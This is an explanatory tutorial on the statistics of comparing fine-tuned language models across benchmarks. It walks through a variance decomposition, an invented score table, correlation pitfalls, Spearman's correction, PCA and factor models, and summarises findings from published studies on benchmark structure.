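# Telling general capability from benchmark-specific effects when comparing fine-tuned models

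## The question, the score table and a worked example

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model after its main training on a very large body of text. Both kinds of training change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes training as the repeated adjustment of these weights using examples. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as solved maths problems or instructions paired with good replies. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, to strengthen it in one field, or to make it safer.

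It is hard to know in advance which training examples and settings will work best, so researchers usually try several. They fine-tune one model (the base model) in different ways, give every version the same tests and rank the versions by score. Because all the versions share a starting point, any difference between them must come from the fine-tuning or from chance.

A *condition* is one fine-tuning setup: its data, method and settings. A *run* is one training of a condition with one random seed, the number that fixes chance choices such as the order of the training examples. A condition can have many runs, each producing a slightly different model. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called *items*, with a rule for scoring the answers. The *score table* has a row for each condition (or run) and a column for each benchmark. Other sources use different terms. *Automated Evaluation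 of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls a benchmark an "evaluation" and uses "testing run" for a whole set of benchmarks put to a model, rather than for a training run.

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape …*, produced 1,070 fine-tuned models from 12 base models and 10 datasets, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Alpaca and UltraChat, two collections of general instructions, raised scores fairly consistently across the benchmarks. Two maths datasets mainly raised scores on the two maths benchmarks. FLAN, a collection made from older language-processing tasks, lowered scores on most benchmarks, but not on Natural Questions, which is close to FLAN's own contents. A single average over the 12 benchmarks would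 hide the differences between these patterns.

### Three readings of a ranking

Suppose one condition has the highest average over several benchmarks. On the shared-capability reading, its training improved a capability that all the benchmarks draw on, so the lead should reappear on most other sensible tests. On the benchmark-specific reading, the training changed performance on particular benchmarks for reasons peculiar to each, for example because the data resembled one benchmark's items or drilled one answer format. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) documents that fine-tuning on yes/no or multiple-choice tasks can damage a model's ability to write coherent free-form text, which distorts its results on safety benchmarks that call for such text. The remaining possibility is chance, either a lucky run or a lucky selection of items.

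A single equation holds all three:

**score = overall mean + benchmark difficulty + loading × general axis + benchmark-specific effect + noise**

In symbols, for condition *c*, benchmark *b* and run *r*:

Y(c, b, r) = m + d(b) + L(b) × G(c) + S(c, b) + e(c, b, r)

The overall mean *m* is the average of the whole table. The difficulty term *d* is a benchmark's average minus *m*. Despite its name, it is positive for an easy benchmark, and it does not affect the ranking because it is the same for every condition. The general axis *G* gives each condition one number that accounts for its standing on many benchmarks. Each benchmark has a loading *L*, which is how strongly, and in which direction, its score moves with that axis. *S* is the part of a condition's score on one benchmark that the axis does not explain but that would recur if the researchers trained the condition again, while the noise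 *e* is the part that would not recur.

If the shared-capability reading is right, the conditions differ widely on *G*, the loadings all have the same sign, and *S* and *e* are small, so the conditions keep roughly the same order on every benchmark. If the effects are benchmark-specific, the conditions hardly differ on *G* and the variation is in *S*. The order on one benchmark then does not reliably predict the order on the next, and the overall winner depends on which benchmarks the researchers included. If the differences are due to chance, *G* and *S* are both close to zero and a second set of runs would produce a different ranking. Real tables usually reflect a mixture of these, so the task is to estimate how much each term contributes.

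That estimate requires more than one run per condition. With a single run, *S* and *e* enter each score only as a sum, so they can't be separated. A run can also go badly in a way that lowers all its scores, and with only one run per condition, this is indistinguishable from a low position on the general axis.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, use a very similar decomposition for more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. They treat performance as the sum of a general factor, a part specific to each benchmark, and item noise. They point out that anyone who publishes a ranking implicitly claims that differences in the combined score reflect differences in capability. Researchers can use the equation to check that claim.

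Studies of many models have found a strong general axis, but this is weak evidence that the differences among four fine-tuned versions of the same model lie along it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that one number per model predicts benchmark scores well, although the order of two models can differ between tasks such as coding and image understanding. But these collections mix small models with large ones, and Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for model size. Fine-tuned versions of one base model are normally all the same size, so their comparison lacks this source of shared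 variation. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), high scores went with specialised training on seven of the eight factors and with size on only one.

### The worked example

The following scores are invented. Four conditions, A to D, start from the same base model, and each score is the percentage of items answered correctly.

| Condition | Maths | Science | Coding | Instruction following | Average |
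|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 44 | 34 | 66 | 49.5 |
| B | 52 | 42 | 32 | 68 | 48.5 |
| C | 48 | 38 | 28 | 72 | 46.5 |
| D | 46 | 36 | 26 | 74 | 45.5 |
| Benchmark average | 50 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 47.5 |

We assume for now that the scores contain no noise, so the differences between models are not due to chance. A has the highest average and D the lowest. From best to worst, the order is A, B, C, D on maths, science and coding. The order is reversed on instruction following, where D leads A by eight points.

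The equation fits this table exactly with one axis. The overall mean is 47.5, and the difficulty terms are +2.5, −7.5, −17.5 and +22.5. On the general axis, A is at +4, B at +2, C at −2 and D at −4. Maths, science and coding have a loading of +1, and instruction following has a loading of −1. A's maths score is then 47.5 + 2.5 + (1 × 4) = 54, and its instruction-following score is 47.5 + 22.5 + (−1 × 4) = 66. The other fourteen scores also match exactly, with every benchmark-specific effect at zero.

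The axis here is a trade-off, so a condition that moves up it gains on three benchmarks and loses on the fourth. A's average is higher only because three of the four benchmarks lie on the side where A is strong, which doesn't show that A is the more capable model in general. If the researchers had replaced science and coding with two more tests of instruction following that gave the same scores as the first, the averages would have been 63 for A, 64 for B, 66 for C and 67 for D. D would then have had the highest average with no change to any model.

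The same sixteen numbers can also be explained with every loading fixed at +1, so that the general axis can only represent an equal gain on every benchmark. The conditions then sit at +2, +1, −1 and −2 on that axis, which are the differences between their averages and 47.5. The remainders are the benchmark-specific effects. For A these are +2 on each of maths, science and coding, and −6 on instruction following; for D the signs are reversed. This account also reproduces every score, but it has large benchmark-specific effects where the first had none. The choice between the two depends on which loadings the analyst allows. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the data, while the usual variance decomposition treats them as equal, so the two methods can give quite different descriptions of the same table.

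This ambiguity is part of a wider problem. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains that a positive correlation between two abilities fits one general ability behind both as well as it fits two separate but related abilities. With suitable parameter values, the two structures imply identical data. A general axis therefore summarizes the scores but does not establish a cause. To identify causes, researchers have to add to the data in the table, for example by running further benchmarks or deliberately changing the training.

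### The statistical terms

**Variance** is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. For a sample, statisticians divide the sum of squared distances by one less than the count. The four maths scores lie 4, 2, −2 and −4 points from their mean of 50, so their variance is (16 + 4 + 4 + 16) / 3, or 13.3. The **standard deviation** is the square root of the variance, here about 3.7 points. Unlike the variance, it is in the same units as the scores.

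The **standard error** of an estimate is the standard deviation it would show if someone repeated the whole measurement many times. For an average over *n* independent items, it is the standard deviation of the item results divided by √n. A model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly scores 86%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. This calculation treats the 500 questions as a sample from a larger stock of similar ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on the fixed set of questions from accuracy on the larger stock, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the larger stock.

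Correlations measure how far two columns of the score table agree. All three common versions run from −1 to +1.

- **Pearson correlation** measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when one column is plotted against the other. Between maths and science in the example it is +1, and between maths and instruction following it is −1.
- **Spearman correlation** is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it ignores the size of the gaps.
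- **Kendall correlation** is the share of pairs of conditions that both columns put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

In the invented table the three correlation measures always agree, because the columns are perfectly correlated. If B and C traded their science scores, the correlation between maths and science would fall to 0.6 (Pearson), 0.8 (Spearman) or 0.67 (Kendall). None of the three is a good guide to the top of a ranking. When Hardy and colleagues compared the leaderboard's order with the order on their general factor, the Spearman correlation was 0.86 and the Kendall correlation was 0.66, so about 83% of pairs kept their order, ignoring ties. But only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% on the general factor.

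### What rides on the answer

The most immediate decision is which condition to scale up by training again with more data or on a bigger base model. If A's lead came from a shared capability, A would be the sensible choice for nearly every purpose. In the example, though, the better choice is A for a tool that solves maths problems and D for an assistant that must follow detailed instructions. A mixture of their training data may also be worth testing. If the noise in the scores were as large as the gaps between conditions, it would be better to spend the money on repeated runs before choosing.

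The other question is whether a gain will carry over to untested tasks. Kearns says that users do not really care how a system does on any particular maths benchmark; they care whether it can do mathematics, because they want it to file taxes or teach children. Suppose there is a fifth benchmark that none of the four conditions has attempted, and that it has no specific effects. A will beat D by eight points if the benchmark's loading is +1, and lose by eight if it is −1. The average of 49.5 does not help predict which will happen. It is more useful to know what the new task has in common with the old ones and why the old scores moved. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a coding benchmark with items taken from a popular tutorial site. The scores are stable and the ranking barely changes on a second test, but the top models lead because they trained on the site and memorised its solutions.

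A condition's lead on a small base model may not carry over to a bigger one. Harada and colleagues found that two training datasets could complement each other in one base model and conflict in another, and nearly all their evidence comes from models of around seven billion weights. A condition that wins on a small model is still a reasonable candidate for a larger one, but its lead needs to be measured again there.

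## Correlation between benchmarks

A simple check for a shared capability is whether the conditions that do well on one benchmark also do well on another. The Pearson correlation measures this using each condition's difference from the benchmark's average. In the invented table, A, B, C and D differ from the average by +4, +2, −2 and −4 on maths, and by the same amounts on science. Multiplying each condition's two differences and adding the products gives 16 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 40. Dividing this by √(40 × 40), where each 40 is one benchmark's sum of squared differences, gives a correlation of +1. On instruction following, every difference has the opposite sign, so the correlation with maths is −1.

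The four benchmarks form six pairs. The three pairs among maths, science and coding correlate at +1, and the three that include instruction following correlate at −1, so the mean correlation is 0. Four unrelated benchmarks would also have a mean near 0, but in this table a single trade-off accounts for every score. Researchers therefore need each pair's correlation, including its sign, as well as the mean.

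### How the choice of models changes a correlation

Suppose that every benchmark has a loading of +1, and that the specific effects and noise on one benchmark are unrelated to those on any other. Two benchmarks then have only the general axis in common. Their covariance, which is the average product of the distances, equals the variance of the conditions on that axis. Each benchmark's own variance is larger, because it also includes specific effects and noise. If that extra amount is the same for both benchmarks, the correlation is

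**r = general variance / (general variance + specific and noise variance)**

Suppose benchmark-specific effects and noise together contribute a variance of 4 to each benchmark's scores, a standard deviation of 2 points. A collection of models of many sizes and years might have a standard deviation of 10 points in general capability, which gives a general variance of 100 and r = 100/104, or 0.96. Fine-tuned versions of one base model might have a standard deviation of only 1 point, which gives a general variance of 1 and r = 1/5, or 0.20. The benchmarks and the amount of noise are the same in both cases, but the correlation is lower in the second because the models differ less in general capability. Statisticians call this effect *restriction of range*.

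A test that is too easy also restricts the range of scores. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) examines models trained to score other models' replies. All scored between 90% and 95% on one group of chat questions, and that group's correlations with other benchmarks were relatively low.

Mixing base models has the opposite effect. Suppose the researchers apply the same four setups to a larger base model, and every score is 20 points higher. The correlation between maths and instruction following is then +0.82 across all eight models, although it is still −1 within each base model. Subtracting each base model's average score on each benchmark before correlating removes the difference between the base models, so the correlation across all eight becomes −1.

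### Correlations among released models

Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a public collection of benchmark results, calculated Spearman correlations between benchmarks in maths, coding, reasoning and other fields. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a coding benchmark predicts a model's rank in maths nearly as well as another maths benchmark does. Epoch AI's data page gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15, and its newsletter gives 15.

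The institute warns that the range of models strongly affects these figures. Models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, so benchmarks with results over a long period tend to correlate highly with each other. METR Time Horizons, for example, has results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough for some models to rank differently on different benchmarks.

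By the formula, a correlation of 0.73 among released models implies that the general variance is about 2.7 times the combined specific and noise variance. If the general variance among fine-tuned models were a tenth as large and the rest stayed the same, the correlation would be about 0.21. A high correlation among released models is therefore weak evidence of a high correlation among a researcher's own fine-tuned models.

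The sign of a correlation can also change depending on which models are included. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found a Spearman correlation of about +0.5 between scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Within that subset, it was −0.68 among the 111 models with 14 to 35 billion weights and −0.30 among the 50 larger ones.

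Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to the mix of model sizes, but much of it remained after they adjusted for size. The correlation was still +0.32 in the full collection and −0.63 in the subset. Differences in training style, or in which models had the detailed results needed to enter the subset, could account for the rest.

If two benchmarks correlate at r, no average with positive weights can correlate with both at more than √((1 + r)/2). This limit is 0.42 for MATH and MuSR in the subset. It is 0 for maths and instruction following in the invented table, where the average of the two scores is 60 for every condition.

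Some pairs of benchmarks stay much more strongly correlated within subgroups. BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 subjects, correlated at between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subgroups that Sha and Zhao tried. The correlation was highest for the Qwen family, but that family contains models of several sizes, so the result does not show that the two benchmarks would correlate as strongly across fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model.

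Even when benchmarks correlate, the cause may be how they are scored. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models, the open ones ranging from 0.5 to 685 billion weights, and kept 48 benchmarks for their main analysis. Capability benchmarks for different concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, generally correlated as strongly as those for the same concept. Safety benchmarks with the same stated concept often correlated weakly, despite the wide range of models. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests correlated negatively with tests of whether it avoids refusing harmless ones, the same kind of trade-off as in the invented table.

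Desai and colleagues then predicted the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they reduced format to whether or not a language model did the scoring, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to about zero. Fine-tuning that makes replies longer or more polished could therefore raise scores on several benchmarks scored by a language model without improving the capabilities that the benchmarks' names suggest. Benchmarks can also agree less when some models are more familiar with a format than others, which is one reason to give every model the same preparation before testing.

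### Noise and Spearman's correction

Noise pulls the correlation between two benchmarks towards zero, because the random variation in one benchmark's scores is normally unrelated to the random variation in the other's. The size of this effect depends on each benchmark's *reliability*, which is the share of the variance among conditions that would reappear if the researchers retrained every condition with new seeds.

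**reliability = (general + specific variance) / (general + specific + noise variance)**

In the fine-tuning case above, the general variance was 1 and the other 4 units combined specific effects and noise. Suppose that 1 of those units is specific and 3 are noise. The reliability is then 2/5, or 0.4. Without noise the correlation would be 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, but the researchers observe 0.20. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

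**corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of first benchmark × reliability of second benchmark)**

With these numbers, the correction gives 0.20/√(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.5, which is the right answer. It does not remove the benchmark-specific effects, because they would recur in new runs.

Averaging several runs of each condition reduces the noise directly. If one run has reliability ρ, the average of K runs has reliability Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ), by the Spearman–Brown formula. Averaging three runs raises the reliability from 0.4 to 0.67 and the observed correlation from 0.20 to 0.33, while the corrected correlation stays at 0.5. As Li and Ni (2026) explain in *Measured or Real?*, the reliability must be for the same number of runs as the correlation. Dividing the three-run correlation by the single-run reliability would give 0.83 instead of 0.5.

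The correction works well when the reliabilities are known, but in practice researchers have to estimate them. When a reliability is low, a small error in its estimate changes the corrected correlation a lot. If the estimate in the example were 0.1 rather than 0.4 for both benchmarks, the corrected correlation would be 2.0, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

Li and Ni applied Spearman's formula to two measures of how hard an image is for a model to learn, using about 500 images in each of 100 classes and averaging each measure over two training runs. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative, and the formula returned correlations beyond ±1 in 70 of the 100 classes, the largest around 24,000. Li and Ni also prove that the expected squared error remains infinite even when the correlation and the reliabilities are estimated from separate runs, because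 the estimated reliability can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

One proposed rule corrects the correlation only when both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then divides by the upper ends of their confidence intervals to keep the correction cautious. In a simulation with 500 units, this cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. A typical fine-tuning comparison has far fewer conditions than that. With the invented variances, six conditions and two runs of each, the reliabilities would usually fail the test and the rule would leave the correlation unchanged.

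Reliability estimates can also be too low for reasons other than chance. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares correlations between questionnaire scales in people with those in language models. The usual formula underestimated reliability for the shorter subscales, so the correction for unreliability raised the human correlations too much.

When both scores come from the same run, any random variation they share inflates the observed correlation, and the correction then inflates it further. In Li and Ni's data, the errors of two measures from the same run correlated at +0.28. Their remedy is to take the two measures from different runs. For the fine-tuning table, this would mean correlating the maths scores from one set of runs with the science scores from another.

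### How many conditions a correlation needs

Comparisons of fine-tuned models often include only a handful of conditions, so correlations between benchmark scores are very imprecise. The usual significance test calculates t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²), where n is the number of conditions. With six conditions, a correlation is significant at the 5% level only if |t| exceeds 2.78, which requires |r| above about 0.81. Two unrelated benchmarks would reach that level in one out of twenty sets of six conditions. The test assumes that the scores roughly follow a normal distribution.

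| Number of conditions | Correlation needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 15 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.28 |

The correlation of 0.20 from the earlier example would need about 97 conditions. With six conditions, even an observed correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.99. Spearman's correction does not help, because it multiplies the uncertainty by the same factor as the correlation.

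Rank correlations are also imprecise when they are based on few models. When the true value is near zero, the standard error of a Spearman correlation is 1/√(n − 1). *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) reports a standard error of about 0.27 for the 15 models it compares, which is small enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none. It also cites earlier advice to use at least ten models. Epoch AI accepted pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. With five models, a correlation is significant at the 5% level only if the two rankings are identical or exactly reversed, so Epoch AI's medians are more informative than the correlation for any single pair.

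A large grid also contains false positives. Ten benchmarks form 45 pairs, and even if all the benchmarks were unrelated, about two pairs would pass the 5% test. Entering several runs of each condition as separate rows makes the sample look larger than it is, because runs of the same condition resemble one another. Desai and colleagues had a similar problem with related models, so they resampled whole model families to calculate their confidence intervals.

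### Models of one size

Two studies come closer to the comparison among A to D because they hold model size constant. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a model with one billion weights, varying the training data and the training objective, such as predicting the next word or filling in missing passages. They then fine-tuned every variant on the same tasks to test whether perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, could show in advance which of two variants would do better.

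Across models of different sizes, lower perplexity generally goes with better results after fine-tuning. Among these 50 variants, however, the one with lower perplexity did better in only 33% to 38% of the 1,225 pairs, depending on the task, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Ignoring ties, this corresponds to a Kendall correlation of between −0.34 and −0.24. Restriction of range alone would have brought the correlation close to zero without making it negative. The sign probably changed because standard perplexity favours variants trained to predict the next word, while training to predict missing passages can prepare a model better for fine-tuning. When perplexity was calculated on missing passages instead, the variant with lower perplexity did better in 61% to 70% of pairs.

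Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) correlated benchmark scores with one another in *The Magic Correlations*. They trained models of two sizes (240 million and one billion weights) on nine mixtures of web pages, code and reference works, gave them all the same fine-tuning, and tested them on 20 benchmarks in four categories. Correlations within a category were often negative. Among the four science benchmarks, the average correlation after fine-tuning was −0.19 for the small models and +0.17 for the larger ones. Commonsense benchmarks had negative averages at both sizes. Fan and colleagues interpret the negative correlations as competition, in which a data mixture that helps one benchmark harms others in its category. They see the science results as a shift from competition to mutual benefit as models grow.

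Nine mixtures are too few to establish that change. The correlation between any two benchmarks would need to be beyond ±0.67 to be significant. If the four science benchmarks were unrelated, the average of their six pairwise correlations would still have a standard deviation of about 0.14 across sets of nine mixtures, so neither −0.19 nor +0.17 is clearly different from zero. Some tests in other categories are also very small. One has 56 items and another has 104.

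If the true correlations averaged 0.79, as they do among released models, either science figure would be very unlikely unless noise hid most of the correlation. Noise does not seem to be the explanation for at least one benchmark, HellaSwag, a commonsense test with 10,042 items. The nine mixtures' HellaSwag scores before and after fine-tuning correlated at 0.99 at both sizes, so the differences between mixtures were stable. However, both studies varied the training before fine-tuning and kept the fine-tuning the same. Conditions that differ only in their fine-tuning could be closer together on the general axis, or further apart if one of them damages the model.

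## Factor analysis and prediction of held-out benchmarks

A large set of benchmarks produces too many correlations to interpret one at a time. Principal component analysis and factor analysis reduce them to a few axes, ideally one. Researchers often cite the share of variance that the first axis explains as evidence of a general capability. But in a comparison of a few fine-tuned models, this share can be high even if there is no such capability.

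### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts by subtracting each benchmark's average from its column of the score table. Analysts usually also divide each column by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not dominate the result. They then find the weights, one for each benchmark, that give the weighted sum of the scores the largest variance. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since the variance could otherwise grow without limit. This weighted sum is the first principal component. Each later component is the weighted sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with all earlier components.

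In matrix terms, a component's weights are an eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and its variance is the matching eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to the number of benchmarks, so

**share of variance = eigenvalue / number of benchmarks**

All four columns of the invented table have the same standard deviation, so the scores can stay in percentage points. Condition A differs from the benchmark averages by +4, +4, +4 and −4. An axis that gives each benchmark a weight of 0.5 ranks the conditions by their average score. It places A at 0.5 × (4 + 4 + 4 − 4) = 4, B at 2, C at −2 and D at −4. The variance of these positions is 13.3, so the axis accounts for only 25% of the four columns' total variance of 4 × 13.3 = 53.3.

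Now we change the last weight to −0.5. A moves to 0.5 × (4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 8, B to 4, C to −4 and D to −8, and the variance rises to 53.3. The weights 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 are the loadings of the first principal component, which accounts for 100% of the variance. We could also use loadings of +1 and −1 and put A at +4. This describes the same axis in different units, since 0.5 × 8 and 1 × 4 both give A's four-point lead over the maths average.

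The negative loading shows that the axis is a trade-off rather than a single general capability, even though its share is 100%. If the instruction-following scores ran in the opposite order, so that A led on every benchmark, the share would still be 100% and all four loadings would be 0.5. Analysts therefore need to check whether the loadings have the same sign, as well as how large the share is. Whether that shared sign is positive or negative doesn't matter, because reversing all four signs gives the same component. Analysts also need to reverse the scores on any benchmark where lower is better, such as an error rate, before they read a negative loading as a trade-off.

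### How few conditions inflate the share

Once we subtract each benchmark's average across conditions, *n* conditions can differ in at most *n* − 1 independent directions. Three conditions therefore produce at most two components with any variance, however many benchmarks there are, and the larger one must account for at least 50% of the total variance. The minimum is 33% for four conditions and 20% for six.

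When scores are random, the first component's share of the variance is usually well above the minimum. If the scores for three conditions on four standardised benchmarks are pure, normally distributed noise, that share averages 72% and exceeds 90% in about one table in fifteen.

Published analyses sometimes use groups this small. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) divided language models into four periods and calculated the first component's share on four benchmarks within each. It was 79% for the three models released before March 2023, 92% for the next eight, 80% for the seven after those and 64% for the four most recent. Noise alone would produce a share close to 79% with three models. Krakauer links the later fall to the arrival of specialised reasoning models, but warns that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

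The participation ratio, which Sha and Zhao use to summarise all the eigenvalues, has the same weakness. It is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if one component has all the variance and *k* if *k* components share it equally. For 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the ratio is 1.7, which indicates heavy overlap between the benchmarks. For random scores, the expected ratio is roughly the product of the number of benchmarks and the number of models, divided by the sum of those two numbers. With four benchmarks and three conditions, this is 12/7, or about 1.7, so a ratio of 1.7 in such a small table would not be evidence of overlap.

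*Parallel analysis*, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the real table's eigenvalues with those of many random tables of the same size. Analysts keep the first component if its eigenvalue exceeds the largest eigenvalue in 95% of the random tables, then compare the second component with the second-largest eigenvalues, and so on. A *permutation test* instead shuffles each column of the real table separately, which preserves every benchmark's set of scores but breaks any link between benchmarks.

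We can work out the permutation test for the invented table by hand. We leave the maths column as it is and shuffle the other three, each of which has 24 possible orders. The first component reaches 100% only if every shuffled column has the same order as maths or the exact reverse. That is 2 of the 24 orders for each column, so the probability is (1/12)³, or 1 in 1,728. The pattern is very unlikely among unrelated benchmarks, even with only four conditions. With just maths and instruction following, the probability would be 1 in 12, which is too high for any result to be significant at the 5% level.

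A significant result shows only that the columns are related. The relation can be a trade-off, as it is here, or the effect of a single bad run.

### Factor models

A principal component is a weighted sum of scores, so it includes some of each benchmark's specific effects and noise. Factor analysis models these separately. With one factor, the standardised score *z* of condition *c* on benchmark *b* is

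**z(c, b) = L(b) × G(c) + U(c, b)**

Here *G* is the general axis, scaled to a variance of 1, *L* is the benchmark's loading, and *U* is the part of the score unique to that benchmark. *U* combines the benchmark-specific effect and noise. Since the unique parts are unrelated to one another, two benchmarks correlate only through *G*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

Suppose three benchmarks correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. A single factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduces these correlations exactly, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of that benchmark's variance that comes from the factor. Here the squares are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49, so the factor accounts for 65% of the total variance. In a PCA of the same correlations, the first component accounts for 76%, because it is a weighted sum of the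 benchmarks and includes some of their unique variance. Some studies instead report a factor's share of the *common* variance, which is the variance explained by all the factors together. This share is always 100% when there is only one factor, so it is important to check which share a study reports.

The other common models add factors for groups of related benchmarks, such as a maths group and an instruction-following group. In the table below, *F* is the factor for a benchmark's group, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two benchmarks in a pair.

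| Model | Score on a benchmark | Correlation within a group | Correlation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | L × G + U | L₁L₂ | L₁L₂ |
| Correlated factors | L × F + U, where the group factors correlate at r | L₁L₂ | L₁L₂ × r |
| Hierarchical | L × F + U, where F = H × G + V | L₁L₂ | L₁L₂ × H₁H₂ |
| Bifactor | L × G + M × F + U, where G and the group factors are uncorrelated | L₁L₂ + M₁M₂ | L₁L₂ |

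The correlated-factors model has no general axis. If language models that are good at maths also tend to follow instructions well, the analyst records that tendency as a correlation between factors. In the hierarchical model, a general axis *G* accounts for this correlation. *G* is connected to a benchmark only through the benchmark's group factor. *H* is the group factor's loading on *G*, and *V* is the part of the group factor that *G* leaves unexplained. In the bifactor model, every benchmark has a direct loading on *G* and a separate loading *M* on its group factor. Hardy and colleagues' decomposition of the Open LLM Leaderboard has this form, with the benchmarks as groups of items.

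These models can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose two maths benchmarks and two instruction-following benchmarks have correlations of 0.64 within each group and 0.32 between groups. The correlated-factors model fits these correlations exactly with loadings of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5 between the factors. So do the hierarchical model with *L* = 0.8 and *H* = 0.71, and the bifactor model with every *L* and *M* at 0.57. With more benchmarks in each group, the hierarchical and bifactor models can fit differently, because the hierarchical model requires the ratio of general to group variance to be the same for every benchmark in a group.

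The more complicated models also need far more conditions than researchers usually have. A bifactor model of 12 benchmarks has 24 loadings to estimate.

### What studies of released models have found

Two early studies came to different conclusions about the number of factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and settled on three correlated factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the prediction of ordinary text). Together the factors accounted for 82% of the variance. The three-factor model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and analysts usually look for at least 0.9. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, put most tasks in the same three groups.

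Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. It accounted for about 66% of the variance, according to Krakauer. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reports that the tests had a mean correlation of 0.73 and that the factor correlated with model size at about 0.6. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the factor achievement rather than intelligence.

Burnell and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to follow instructions (instruction tuning) tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of +0.44) and lower on the language-modelling factor (−0.50). This resembles the trade-off in the invented table. But the models also differed in developer, age and size, so instruction tuning may not be the only cause.

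Later studies report very different shares for the first axis. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the institute's collection of benchmark results. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combines results from 30 benchmarks for agents, which are models connected to software that lets them take actions.

| Study | Models | Columns | Method | Share on first axis |
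|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | PCA | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Krsteski and colleagues | 55 | 5 groups of benchmarks | PCA | 54.8% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | PCA | About 50% |
| Krsteski and colleagues | 162–169 | 9–28 benchmarks | PCA | 25.0–33.5% |
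| Sha and Zhao | 153 | 1,140 coding tasks | PCA | 16.5% |

The two highest figures are not independent, because both studies took their scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests many models the same way. In the study of 156 models, every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, and parallel analysis supported a single factor.

Some of the variation in the table comes from the number of benchmarks or benchmark groups in each analysis. If every pair correlates at *r*, the first component's share with *p* of them is (1 + (*p* − 1) × *r*) / *p*. A correlation of 0.2 gives a share of 36% with five benchmarks but 23% with 28. This difference in number does not fully explain the gap between Krsteski and colleagues' two results, however. If all pairs within each analysis correlate equally, 54.8% across five groups implies a correlation of 0.44, and 33.5% across nine benchmarks implies 0.25.

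Their group scores combine several benchmarks, so benchmark-specific effects partly cancel out. Missing scores probably matter too. Krsteski and colleagues replaced each missing score with the benchmark's mean, which weakens correlations. Doing this to a random half of one benchmark's scores lowers a correlation of 0.8 with another benchmark to 0.57. Some benchmarks had results for only five models, so nearly all their scores were replaced with the mean. Epoch AI instead estimated missing scores from the five most similar models, which may make benchmarks look more alike than they are.

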